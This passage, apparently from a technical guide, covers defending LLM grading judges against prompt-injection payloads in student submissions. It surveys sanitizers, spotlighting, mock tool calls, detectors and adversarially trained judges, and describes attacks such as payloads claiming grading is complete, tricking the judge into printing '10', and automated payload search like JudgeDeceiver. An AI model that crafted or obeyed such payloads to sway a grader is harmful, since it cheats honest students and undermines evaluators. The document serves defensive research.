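An operator who tested only attacked wrong answers would see the attack success rate fall from 50% to 10% and might test nothing else. But honest correct answers lose six marks per hundred after sanitizing. Two more honest wrong answers in every hundred now pass, perhaps because the sanitizer repaired them. Correct answers with a payload lose the most marks in this example, as they would if the sanitizer cut some of the student's working along with the payload.

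The judge rejected 5% of honest correct answers in their original form and 11% after they were sanitized. Someone who tested only the sanitized text would attribute the full 11% to the sanitizer.

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, show that a security score can reveal little about honest work. They tested defenses that approve or refuse each action an AI agent proposes. Their security score, leakage, is the share of unneeded actions a defense allows, with more weight on harmful ones. They also ran 97 honest tasks with each defense and then without it.

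| Defense | Leakage | Honest tasks completed without it | Honest tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 10.3% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 85.6% | 50.5% |

The two defenses leaked almost equally, but AC4A stopped the agent from finishing about a third of the honest tasks. Sharma and colleagues also scored two extreme defenses for comparison, one that allows everything and one that refuses everything. The defense that refuses everything leaks nothing but is useless. For a grading service, the equivalent of refusing everything is a sanitizer that returns an empty text. An operator can include one in the comparison to check that the chosen measures don't rank it first.

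### Counting verdict flips

A verdict flip is a change of verdict on the same submission between its original and its sanitized version. Its meaning depends on whether the submission deserved to pass:

| True quality | YES becomes NO | NO becomes YES |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The student loses a mark | The sanitizer has helped a fallible judge |
| Wrong | The judge now catches the mistake | The mistake, or the evidence of it, may have gone |

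Counting correct and wrong answers together can hide the harm a sanitizer does. If sanitizing flips the evaluator's verdict from YES to NO on 30 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, accuracy doesn't change, but 30 students lose marks they earned.

When the judge gives scores, the operator can record how many points each essay gained or lost. The average change can also hide the sanitizer's effect, because a sanitizer that raises half the scores by three points and lowers the rest by three has an average effect of zero.

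The counts measure how often something went wrong, but to find out what, someone has to read the original and sanitized versions of the flipped submissions side by side. Twenty pairs may be enough to show that every lost mark involved a superscript.

### Subtracting the judge's own noise

A language model can give different verdicts on identical text, and an operator who overlooks this will mistake those differences for effects of the sanitizer. The model's temperature controls how randomly it picks each word, and setting it to zero is supposed to make the verdicts repeatable. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested this by running four judges ten times each on the same material, with a fixed model version and a temperature of zero. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of the verdicts in pairwise comparisons still changed, depending on the judge and the material.

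Most of this noise comes from close calls. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the rate on one benchmark was 4.9% overall but about 40% among comparisons whose verdict ever changed, implying that about one comparison in eight was unstable. Ayyagari suspects rounding differences and the way shared servers group requests, but didn't isolate the cause. The ranking of the competing models barely changed between runs even though some verdicts did, so a stable average doesn't guarantee stable verdicts for individual students.

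Noise can be greater at higher temperatures. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two small GPT judges at a temperature of 1, and each changed about 14% of its verdicts. The study used only 29 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 20%. The least stable tasks were mostly in coding, writing and reasoning, which schools also grade.

The remedy is to judge the original text twice. Let $d_{\text{sanitized}}$ be the share of verdicts that differ between the original and the sanitized version, and $d_{\text{repeat}}$ the share that differ between two runs on the original. Then

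$$\text{flips added by the sanitizer} \approx d_{\text{sanitized}} - d_{\text{repeat}}$$

If 8% of verdicts change after sanitizing and 5% change on a plain repeat, the sanitizer accounts for roughly 3%.

Sharma and colleagues used this control to find out whether their results depended on how the agents' tasks were worded. They ran each defense again on reworded tasks, and again on the identical tasks. The effect of the wording is the change after rewording minus the change on a repeat. These are changes in leakage, in percentage points:

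| Defense | Identical tasks again | Reworded tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC4A | +2.5 | +4.7 | +2.2 |
| CaMeL | −0.7 | −3.0 | −2.3 |
| Claude Code Auto | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.9 |
| Permission Assistant | −1.9 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Progent | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

AC4A leaked almost five points more after the rewording, but about half of that increase also appeared when the original tasks were run again unchanged. The difference the repeat makes is even clearer in the individual verdicts, which matched the first run's on 91.6% of the actions after rewording and on 91.2% after a plain repeat. Someone who had run only the reworded tasks would have attributed the changed verdicts on 8.4% of the actions to the wording, though the true figure may be close to zero.

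A single repeat is a noisy measurement. Sharma and colleagues ran AC4A three times on identical tasks. Compared with the first run, leakage was 2.5 points higher in the second and 1.5 points lower in the third. With the third run as the control, the difference for AC4A would have been 6.2 points. Several repeats give a range, and a change within that range is not evidence of damage.

Repeats also help with single submissions. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge for published rankings. If a judge accepts the original in all five runs and rejects the sanitized version in all five, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a judge that decided by coin toss would produce this pattern about once in a thousand attempts.

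Caching and model updates can both ruin the control. Many services cache replies, so a second request may return the stored verdict and make the judge look perfectly stable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) bypassed the cache when a judge called Luna marked 82 cases twice, and 11 verdicts changed. The same study's main runs requested the latest version of Jev, a decision model, without logging which version replied, so a model update between the original and sanitized runs would have looked like an effect of the sanitizer.

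A separate stability check, which did log the version, ran Jev five times on each case from a set of chemistry answers. Jev's verdict changed at least once on 2.9% of the cases, and in all of those cases its average probability for one verdict was between 0.4 and 0.6. An operator whose judge reports probabilities can therefore predict which verdicts are likely to change between passes even without the sanitizer.

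Paraphrasers and refilling models add their own randomness, so a detail that survives one run may disappear in another. The operator should also run the sanitizer on each submission several times.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test shows whether a sanitizer has shifted the verdicts in one direction by more than chance would explain. It is made for paired results, where the same submissions appear in both conditions, and it uses only the submissions whose verdicts changed. Suppose the judge marks 300 odd but correct answers before and after sanitizing:

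| | Sanitized: YES | Sanitized: NO |
|---|---|---|
| Original: YES | 255 | 30 |
| Original: NO | 8 | 7 |

The judge accepted 285 of the original answers and 263 of the sanitized versions. Thirty answers went from YES to NO, and 8 went from NO to YES. If the sanitizer had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, because two runs on equivalent text are interchangeable. In 38 tosses, a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 8 only about once in 2,000 times ($p \approx 0.0005$), so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

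When there are many changes, a simple formula gives almost the same answer:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-8)^2}{38} \approx 12.7$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. With fewer than about 25 changes, the exact coin-toss calculation is safer.

An unpaired test would compare 285 out of 300 with 263 out of 300 as if they came from different students. It would usually be less sensitive, because it would count the 262 unchanged verdicts as a source of uncertainty.

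The test detects only a net shift. If 40 verdicts changed in each direction, $\chi^2$ would be zero even though 80 students got a different result. The operator should therefore run the test separately for correct and wrong submissions, and compare the total number of changes with the repeat-run control.

Choosing the wrong starting sample can also make the test useless. If an operator tests only answers that the judge accepted the first time, $c$ must be zero, because no answer can go from NO to YES. Any random change in verdict will then count as a lost mark, and a harmless sanitizer will appear to damage honest work. The operator should select answers by their true verdict, regardless of what the judge said about them.

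### Planting details and counting survivors

A submission can lose its content without a verdict flip. If a judge accepts blank answers, for instance, a correct answer that the sanitizer deletes will still get a YES. Planting details avoids the problem because it doesn't involve the judge at all. The operator puts a known detail into an honest submission, runs the sanitizer and looks for the detail in the result. Here are some invented examples:

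| Detail | Planted text | Acceptable result | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 3.7 seconds | 3.7 s | 37 seconds |
| Negation | Glass does not conduct | Glass fails to conduct | Glass conducts |
| Unit | 5 mW | 5 milliwatts | 5 MW |
| Rare term | hyponatremia | hyponatremia | dehydration |

If a sanitizer only cleans characters or deletes passages, a program can search its output for the exact text. A paraphraser may legitimately replace "does not" with "fails to", so a person or a second model has to check paraphrased wording. Whether a substitute is acceptable also depends on the question. "Low blood sodium" can replace "hyponatremia" in an essay on marathon running but not in a test of medical vocabulary.

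Sharma and colleagues used an automatic check of this kind when a model reworded their agents' tasks. It discarded any version that did not preserve every name, amount, file name, address and identifier exactly. The check suited their tasks, where a wrong account number would have changed the right answer, but it would not have detected a missing "not".

Operators should vary the position of the details, because a sanitizer with a length limit will cut off the end of long texts. The details should also look natural, because a detector could flag a strange number in the middle of an essay when it would not have flagged an ordinary one.

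A sanitizer can keep every number and unit and still change the meaning. For example, a paraphraser might turn a student's "5 mg for 10 days" into "10 mg for 5 days". Counting the numbers that appear only in the sanitized version is also useful. In the earlier example of the hall with 54 seats, this count would pick up the 56 in the paraphrase, where the sanitizer had corrected the student's multiplication.

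Counting what survives by type, such as digits or negations, shows which submissions are at risk. Retention can't show this because it only counts characters. For example, a sanitizer that keeps every digit but loses one negation in ten would be tolerable for arithmetic but dangerous for essays about law.

### Similarity scores that stay high

An operator could use software to measure how similar the original and sanitized texts are, instead of planting details. The usual method uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists as vectors and equals 1 if they point in exactly the same direction.

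These scores can remain high when a sanitizer reverses what the student said. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) used nine embedding models to compare a sentence saying that polar bear DNA may help fight obesity with a paraphrase and a negated version. People had rated the paraphrase 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. The models scored the paraphrase between 0.82 and 0.95 and the negation between 0.93 and 0.97. Eight models scored the negation higher, and the ninth scored the two equally. A service that required a similarity of at least 0.9 would have accepted the negation with all nine models and rejected the paraphrase with six.

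That example is worse than average. Among pairs that people rated as nearly identical in meaning, the paraphrase was closer than the negation in 77% of cases. An operator would still be wrong to rely on a check that rates the opposite meaning as closer in almost a quarter of cases. Cao made the models more sensitive to negation by giving more weight to the numbers that reflect it, so a specialized check could do better than a standard one.

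Numbers cause similar trouble. BERTScore, another common measure, matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarity scores. *FinNuE* (2025) describes two pairs of financial sentences. The percentages differed by 0.44 points in one pair and 36 points in the other. BERTScore gave the pair with the larger difference the higher score, 0.976 compared with 0.964.

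Unrelated text can get a respectable BERTScore. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) examines systems that try to reconstruct language from brain recordings. Fixed outputs that ignored the recordings still got non-trivial scores, because fluent, generic text overlaps with almost anything. The researchers treat such scores only as a rough guide and also report measures that count wrong words and characters. An operator can judge whether 0.85 is a high score by also scoring each student's essay against a classmate's.

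A language model can check meaning more directly, but a text can pass this check and still mislead a model, as with D-Judge's rewrites. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to paraphrase factual questions so that other models would answer them wrongly. A language model confirmed that each paraphrase meant the same as the original. On questions that GPT-5 had first answered correctly, a single paraphrase led to a wrong answer 6% to 10% of the time, depending on the dataset.

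An ordinary paraphraser would probably cause fewer errors, since it isn't trained to cause them. GPT-5 might also have made some of these errors if asked the original questions again, because the researchers started from questions it had answered correctly. They also tested GPT-5 on answering questions rather than judging submissions.

Yu and colleagues also measured how often different models preserved a question's meaning when paraphrasing it. Qwen2.5-3B preserved it 65% of the time and Qwen3-8B 99% of the time, but Qwen3-8B did so mainly by returning near copies, which might also leave a payload intact. DeepSeek-V3 preserved the meaning 96% of the time while varying the wording much more. An operator comparing paraphrasers should therefore consider how much they change the wording as well as how well they preserve meaning.

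### When a defense lowers every score

Attack success rates can make a harmful sanitizer look effective. Suppose a payload raises an essay's score by 1.5 points out of ten, and a sanitizer fails to remove it but damages every essay enough to lower its score by two points. The attacked essay ends up half a point below its original score. An operator who counts an attack as successful only when the score rises would wrongly credit the sanitizer with stopping this one.

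Comparing the attacked essay with an honest essay that went through the same sanitizer reveals what happened. Let $S$ be the judge's score, $x$ the honest essay, $x_a$ the same essay with a payload and $T$ the sanitizer. Then

$$S(T(x_a)) - S(x) = \underbrace{S(T(x_a)) - S(T(x))}_{\text{what the payload still gains}} + \underbrace{S(T(x)) - S(x)}_{\text{what honest students lose}}$$

In the example, −0.5 is the sum of +1.5 and −2. The attacker still gains exactly as much over honest classmates as before.

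RobustJudge, Li, Xu and colleagues' framework for testing LLM judges, has this weakness. It adjusts the change in an answer's score for any change in the answer's quality, and counts an attack as successful only if the adjusted change is positive. With retokenization as the defense, 16.7% of attacks succeeded, and the average adjusted change was clearly negative.

The low success rate seems to favor retokenization, but the negative average change is a reason for caution. A defense that only canceled the attack should bring the average change back to about zero, so something else must have lowered the scores. The judge may have noticed the payload and penalized it, which would be welcome. Or retokenization may have made all text harder to judge, in which case honest students would lose marks too.

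Both figures describe attacked answers, so settling the question requires retokenizing honest answers in the same way and scoring them with the same judge. If the honest answers keep their scores, 16.7% is a good result, but if their scores fall as much as those of the attacked answers, the defense has mostly lowered scores for all answers. Jain and colleagues found that retokenization made two chatbots' answers worse, which is a reason to run this check before adopting retokenization for a judge.

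### Scoring both sides

Shill and Nandi found the same kind of error throughout tests of AI-text detectors. Researchers usually alter only the machine-written texts and compare them with untouched human ones. If $H$ and $M$ are the human and machine texts, $H_a$ and $M_a$ the same texts after alteration $a$, and $S$ the detector's score, this one-sided measure is

$$\text{AUROC}_1(a) = \text{AUROC}(S(H), S(M_a))$$

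AUROC, as before, is the chance that a machine text scores higher than a human one. The two-sided measure alters both groups:

$$\text{AUROC}_2(a) = \text{AUROC}(S(H_a), S(M_a))$$

They tested nine detectors on eleven alterations from one corpus and seven from another, for a total of 162 combinations. In 39 of these, the one-sided AUROC rose, as if altering the text had helped the detector, and 31 of the increases were statistically significant. None was still a significant increase when both groups were altered. In 93 of the 162 combinations, the two-sided AUROC was significantly lower than on clean text.

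| Detector and alteration | Clean text | Only machine text altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, invisible characters | 0.752 | 0.996 | 0.576 |
| RADAR, translation into another language and back | 0.921 | 0.956 | 0.554 |

Inserting invisible characters made both human and machine texts look machine-written to the log-likelihood detector. In the one-sided test, which altered only the machine texts, the detector separated the two almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing when both were altered.

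Since a sanitizer alters everyone's text, the operator should compare how well the judge separates good submissions from bad ones before and after sanitizing.

The pass mark also has to stay the same in every condition. Shill and Nandi kept each detector's threshold unchanged. DetectRL had used a new threshold for each condition, which makes it impossible to see whether more innocent writers would be flagged. If an operator lowered the pass mark to fit the sanitized essays, a sanitizer that took ten points off every student's score would appear harmless.

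Results for short submissions should be reported separately. When the texts were cut to 50 words, RADAR's detection rate seemed to improve from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts of that length. Shill and Nandi name exam answers as one place where such false accusations will concentrate. A combined figure for essays and short answers could hide a similar failure.

### Attackers who know the sanitizer

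Payloads written before the sanitizer existed show how it handles old attacks, but students who hear how it works will write new ones. Research on image classifiers had the same problem years earlier. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) tested 49 models from published defenses with a stronger set of standard attacks. For all but one model, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, and in 13 cases the difference was more than 10%.

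Those attacks were not even tailored to the defenses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) studies each defense, including its source code, and then designs an attack against it.

For a grading service, the tester should have the sanitizer's rules and be able to see its output for any text. The tester should target the sanitizer and the judge together, since a payload that survives the sanitizer is useless if the judge ignores it. A tester might hide a payload in the answer box that an extractor reads, or write one that a paraphraser will restate faithfully. The number of attempts should match the real threat, from one in an exam to thousands in training.

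If the tester succeeds, the operator will probably make the sanitizer stricter. That changes what it does to honest work, so all the honest submissions have to go through it again. Otherwise the service would combine attack results from the new version with measurements of damage to honest work from the old one.

### Comparing losses with gains

The example of 10,000 submissions can now include attacks. The sanitizer causes 90 false rejections. Suppose it also cuts the attack success rate from 50% to 10%, where a success means that the judge accepts a wrong answer. Each attack then has a 40% chance of being one that the sanitizer stops, so with $A$ attacks it prevents $0.4A$ false acceptances. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the sanitizer pays for itself only when

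$$0.4A > 90, \quad \text{so} \quad A > 225$$

More than 225 of the 10,000 submissions, or 2.25%, have to be attacks. In general, the number needed is

$$A > \frac{r \times L}{s_0 - s_1}$$

where $L$ is the number of false rejections that the sanitizer adds, $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the attack success rates without and with it, and $r$ is how many false acceptances the school considers as bad as one false rejection.

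| Assumption | Attacks needed in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| As above | More than 225 |
| A false rejection is twice as bad | More than 450 |
| Informed attackers succeed 30% of the time | More than 450 |
| Informed attackers succeed 45% of the time | More than 1,800 |
| The operator fixes the sanitizer so that it spares odd answers | More than 75 |

The third and fourth rows show why the test with informed attackers matters. Honest students lose the same 90 marks whether or not the sanitizer still stops any attackers. The last row assumes that the fix doesn't let more attacks through. If all 60 odd answers failed because of one rule about superscripts, removing that rule would help more than debating whether 2.25% of students cheat.

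The calculation treats all false rejections alike, but two thirds of them are among the 150 unusual answers, which make up only 2.5% of the correct ones. A school may decide that this is unfair to the students who write such answers, even if the sanitizer does better overall.

### How many submissions are enough

A test that finds no damage has limits that depend on its size. Suppose the sanitizer spoils a share $p$ of odd correct answers. The chance of seeing no damage in 300 independent cases is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so zero flips in 300 cases rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate much above 1%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly $3/n$:

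| Cases without a flip | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ordinary answers may need a larger sample than odd ones because there are more of them. A 1% rate of lost marks would affect one or two of the 150 odd answers but 58 of the 5,850 ordinary correct answers, nearly twice the 30 that the sanitizer actually spoils in the example. Even if a sample of 300 ordinary answers showed no lost marks, most of the damage could still be among the ordinary answers.

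Since the test collection contains a far larger share of odd answers than real classes do, its overall loss rate will be too high. The operator has to weight each group by its real size. In the example, that means multiplying 40% by 150 and 0.5% by 5,850 and adding the results, which gives about 90.

An LLM judge will rarely produce zero flips in 300 cases, because it changes some verdicts even when the text is identical. The $3/n$ rule works better for planted details and for rule-based verifiers, which give the same result every time. For a noisy judge, the operator can calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the flip rate and the repeat-run rate.

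All these figures depend on the cases being independent. Three hundred answers with a superscript 2 mostly test one cleaning rule three hundred times, and they don't test Persian joiners or decimal commas. Sharma and colleagues found that, with their agents, using more than a quarter of the tests for each task hardly changed the leakage score, because most of the defenses wrote one policy per task and applied it to every test. The researchers calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks instead of single tests. An operator can likewise resample whole questions or whole kinds of notation, and will usually learn more from thirty kinds with ten examples each than from one kind with three hundred.

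## Choosing a defense that keeps the original text

If tests show that a sanitizer makes honest students lose too many marks, the operator can defend the judge in other ways. Some defenses leave the submission as the student wrote it, and others sanitize it but keep the original available for the verdict.

### Marking the submission as data

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, proposed marking untrusted text so that a language model can distinguish it from the operator's instructions. The instructions explain the mark and tell the model not to obey anything inside it. The three versions would present a student's answer like this:

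| Method | What the judge receives |
|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<<The answer is 2⁻³>>` |
| Datamarking | `The^answer^is^2⁻³` |
| Encoding (base64) | `VGhlIGFuc3dlciBpcyAy4oG7wrM=` |

Hines and colleagues tested delimiters, datamarking, and encoding on 1,000 documents with a planted instruction to output a single keyword. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiters cut the attack success rate by about half. When the model summarized documents, datamarking cut the rate from about 50% to 3%, and encoding cut it to zero.

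Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5's performance on four ordinary language benchmarks. Encoding reduced it badly because the model sometimes decoded the text incorrectly, and only GPT-4 handled encoded text well. A judge that made a decoding mistake would also lose content silently, and the operator could not find the loss by comparing the sanitizer's input and output.

Datamarking can also obscure parts of a student's work. If the marker is a caret, a student's 10^2 looks like two separate words, so Hines and colleagues suggest a character that ordinary text never contains. Their method replaces all white space, which could hide the line breaks in a Python program or a poem. They suggest encoding for inputs such as code. Microsoft now offers encoding as a setting that is off by default. It warns in its documentation that encoding makes documents longer and that the model sometimes mentions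 the encoding in replies.

Later tests were much less favorable. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, found that spotlighting gave Gemini 2.0 only marginal protection, even against attacks not designed to get around it. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), six kinds of attack succeeded 28.3% of the time on a small Qwen model with spotlighting and 32.1% without it. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports that harmful requests to a Llama model with spotlighting succeeded 7.0% of the time when the attacker used fixed prompts and 31.3% when the attacker could adapt. The rate probably rose because an attacker with several attempts can persuade the model to stop treating the marked text as data.

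Delimiters did no better with judges. In the tests by Li, Xu and colleagues, attacks succeeded 61% of the time on average with delimiters and 60% without any defense. *PARSE* (2026) also points out that marking gives the model no useful signal when a payload looks like ordinary content. Putting delimiters around a persuasive abstract, for example, doesn't make it less persuasive.

### Where the submission goes in the prompt

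Developers train chat models to give messages in some roles more authority than messages in others. OpenAI's published rules give no authority to tool results, the text that comes back when a model uses a search engine or another program. Gros and Gleave (2026) therefore expected judges to be safer if the operator presented each submission as the result of a pretend tool call (*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*).

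They ran an automated search for payloads against each prompt layout, then tested the best payloads on new questions. The payload replaced the entire answer. This table shows how often four judges accepted it as a correct solution to a school mathematics problem:

| Judge | Everything in one message | Instructions in a separate message | Separate, with a warning | Submission as a tool result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
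| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 43% | 2% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71% | 75% | 65% | 97% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 66% | 36% | 91% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 57% | 52% | 91% |

The pretend tool call made all four judges easier to fool. Across all seven judges and three tasks, Gros and Gleave found evidence of harm in 29 of 60 comparisons and of benefit in one. They suspect that models learn in training to trust tool results, which are usually factual, so a payload claiming that a program has already verified the answer becomes more convincing.

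The warning told the judge that the submission was untrusted and might try to manipulate the verdict. It nearly eliminated successful attacks on GPT-5.4 but did little for Haiku. Across the study, adding a warning clearly helped in 7 of 42 comparisons and clearly hurt in 3. Gros and Gleave also tested honest answers in every layout, and most judges' verdicts stayed about the same, so a warning can usually be tried with little effect on how honest answers are judged.

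The position of a warning seems to matter. In the Gemini tests, a description of prompt injection placed before the untrusted text barely helped, while a warning placed after it worked much better. Their wording also differed, so position may not fully explain the result. Repeating the task after the untrusted text cut successful attacks on the small Qwen model from 32.1% to 16.3%, but it did not help the judge that Li, Xu and colleagues tested.

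They found that the rest of the judge's prompt can matter even more. A payload written as if the grading were already finished succeeded against Mistral-7B 96% of the time with one widely used prompt, 38% with a plainer one, and 14% with one found by an automated search for a better prompt.

Asking the judge for a comparison instead of a score can also help. The strongest attack in the same study always raised the score given by the judge Openchat-3.5, but made it choose the attacked answer over a reference answer only 28% of the time. A school could have the judge compare each essay with a sample essay of known quality, though the school would learn only which of the two is better.

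Finally, the operator should check the program that reads the verdict. Gros and Gleave's original software took the first score in the judge's reply, so a payload could succeed by getting the judge to repeat "10" before it gave its real score. Taking the last score instead greatly reduced the payloads' typical success rate.

### Sanitizing only what a detector flags

A service can sanitize only the submissions that a detector flags. In the running example of 10,000 submissions, sanitizing everything causes 90 false rejections and cuts the attack success rate from 50% to 10%. The service could add the language-model detector that Li, Xu and colleagues tested, which flagged 65% of attacked answers and a third of honest ones.

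If the detector flags odd answers no more often than others, false rejections fall from 90 to 30. But the attacks it misses reach the judge unaltered, so the overall success rate is

$$0.65 \times 10\% + 0.35 \times 50\% = 24\%$$

The assumption about odd answers may well be wrong, since many detectors look for unusual text. If this detector flagged all 60 of the odd answers that the sanitizer damages and 10 of the 30 ordinary ones, 70 students would still lose marks.

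Attackers can also write payloads that the detector misses. Al Masoud and colleagues describe JudgeDeceiver, an attack that uses automated search to find payloads for LLM judges. Three detectors missed between 40% and 100% of its payloads. In the tests on the small Qwen model, attacks succeeded 32.1% of the time with no detector and between 27.9% and 33.8% of the time with three other detectors. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing such defenses, found that leading defenses generalized poorly beyond the tests their developers had used.

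A detector can be useful without changing the text. Microsoft's detector has an "annotate" setting that records a detection but lets the text through. An operator could run a detector this way for a few weeks and read what it flags before deciding whether to sanitize anything.

### Judging both versions

A service can also have the judge mark both the original and the sanitized version. If the verdicts agree, the service uses that verdict. If they differ, it sends the submission to a stronger judge or a teacher. None of the studies described here tested this scheme for sanitizers, so the case for it rests on reasoning and the numbers in the running example.

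Suppose 100 of the 10,000 submissions are wrong answers with a payload. The judge accepts 50 of them in the original and 10 after sanitizing. Suppose also that the sanitizer repairs 40 honest wrong answers, and that another 100 verdicts change by chance because the judge is noisy. These submissions then go to review:

| Reason for disagreement | Original | Sanitized | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sanitizer damaged a correct answer | YES | NO | 90 |
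| The sanitizer removed a working payload | YES | NO | 40 |
| The sanitizer repaired a wrong answer | NO | YES | 40 |
| The judge changed its verdict by chance | Either | Either | 100 |
| Total | | | 270 |

The scheme needs twice as many judge calls. A teacher must also do 270 reviews, which take 13.5 hours at three minutes each. If the teacher is always right, none of the 90 students loses a mark, the 40 payloads fail, and the 40 repairs earn nothing.

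That is much better than sanitizing everything and trusting the result, but using no sanitizer would also have spared the 90 students and left the 40 repaired answers marked wrong. The gain over leaving the text alone is the 40 stopped attacks, at about 20 minutes of a teacher's time each, plus a second look at some close calls. A service could save time by letting the verdict stand without review whenever the judge rejects the original. If the verdicts that change by chance split evenly between the two directions, this leaves 180 reviews, or nine hours. This shortcut would miss correct answers that the judge can read only after cleaning, and those it rejects because it treats an added note as suspect.

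Some errors never reach review because both verdicts agree:

- The sanitizer misses a payload, and the judge accepts the wrong answer twice. This happens 10 times in the example.
- The judge doesn't understand an odd but correct answer in either version and rejects it twice.
- A payload gets a wrong answer accepted, then a paraphraser removes the payload but corrects the answer, so the judge accepts that version too.

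The last case could mislead an operator who treats agreement as confirmation, because the two verdicts come from the same judge reading closely related texts and so are not independent.

A stronger judge is cheaper than a teacher for these reviews, but the payload might work on that judge too. JudgeDeceiver payloads developed on a small Llama model had an 88% success rate against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% against GPT-4, both now old models. The reviewer should therefore see both versions with the differences highlighted.

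For essays, the operator has to decide how large a difference in score counts as a disagreement. This limit should be larger than the differences between repeated runs on the same text. A sanitizer that lowers every essay's score by slightly less than the limit will cause no reviews, so the operator also needs to monitor the average change in score.

### Changing the reference answer instead

Another defense is to judge the same text twice, changing only the reference answer. Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, first compare an answer with the true reference and then with a deliberately false one, such as "penguin". An honest correct answer should pass the first comparison and fail the second. If an answer passes both, the judge's verdict apparently doesn't depend on the reference, and the system reports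 an attack. For example, a judge persuaded by a student's claim that a teacher approved the answer will probably pass it whether the reference is 2⁻³ or "penguin".

Liu and colleagues used 600 questions, each with a correct answer, a wrong answer and an attack that reworded the question. GPT-4o accepted 95.8% of the attacks when it made only the first comparison. Adding the second comparison caught nearly all of the attacks but lowered the share of correct answers GPT-4o accepted from 97.8% to 94.7%. With Llama-3.1-8B, that share fell from 89.3% to 20.2%, so the method needs a capable judge.

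The prompts make the result look stronger than it is. The first tells the judge to output 1 if the answer "aligns with the question", which a reworded question arguably does. The second tells it to output 1 for a rephrased question even though the reference is false. The judge therefore had instructions for recognizing this particular attack, and other payloads might be harder to catch.

The method can't help with essays, which have no single reference answer. It would also miss a student who lists five possible answers, one of them right, because the judge could accept the list when comparing it with the true reference and reject it when comparing it with the false one, "penguin".

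*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends having several different judges evaluate the same text. Filters can recognize planted commands, but persuasive text that contains no commands is easier to detect when the judges disagree about it.

### Correcting scores for length and style

If judges favor long or heavily formatted answers, an operator can leave the answers alone and correct the results afterwards. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) does this for a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the instruction and the difference in length. In simplified form,

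$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(\text{model} + \text{length difference} + \text{instruction})$$

where $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. Setting the length term to zero estimates how often the model would have won with answers as long as the baseline's. For example, a model that wins 70% of comparisons has a sum of about 0.85. If 0.6 of that comes from longer answers, the corrected win rate is $\sigma(0.25)$, or about 56%. This correction increased the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

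Chatbot Arena later applied a similar correction to its votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that correcting for length and markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, changed the ranking. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji and emotional tone to the correction. Arena acknowledges that these corrections are observational. If cheerful answers also tend to be better, correcting for cheerfulness may remove credit for quality.

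Judges need separate corrections because their preferences differ. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content in markdown and in plain prose. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, was between 0.40 and 0.76 for four judges but only 0.10 for GPT-4o. When one answer was a padded version of the other, Llama 3.3 strongly favored the longer one, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter.

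These methods work for ranking models, which produce hundreds of answers each, but are less suitable for marking one student's essay. An essay may be long because it covers more, and a correction based on other essays can't detect whether this one is padded. When Soumik cut answers short so that the longer version was more complete, every judge preferred the longer one at least 88% of the time. A correction also can't undo the effect of a payload containing an instruction to award full marks.

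### Training the judge to resist attacks

Training the judge to resist attacks leaves the submission unchanged. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu trained each judge on 10,000 examples, half of which it should accept. That half contained reference answers written in untidy ways. The half it should reject contained attack strings alone, ordinary wrong answers, and attack strings inside plausible solutions. The researchers sorted the attack strings into nine kinds, including chat markers, imitation reference-answer headings and short everyday text.

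The table shows how Omni-Judge then handled strings found on other model families. As before, one successful string is enough for a false acceptance.

| Attack strings used in training | False acceptances | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 98.5% |
| 265, sampled as found | 32.3% | 100% |
| 265, with equal exposure to all nine kinds | 10.0% | 100% |
| 10, at least one of each kind | 4.0% | 100% |
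| 5, each of a different kind | 1.3% | 83.5% |
| 50, mostly of two kinds | 99.9% | 100% |

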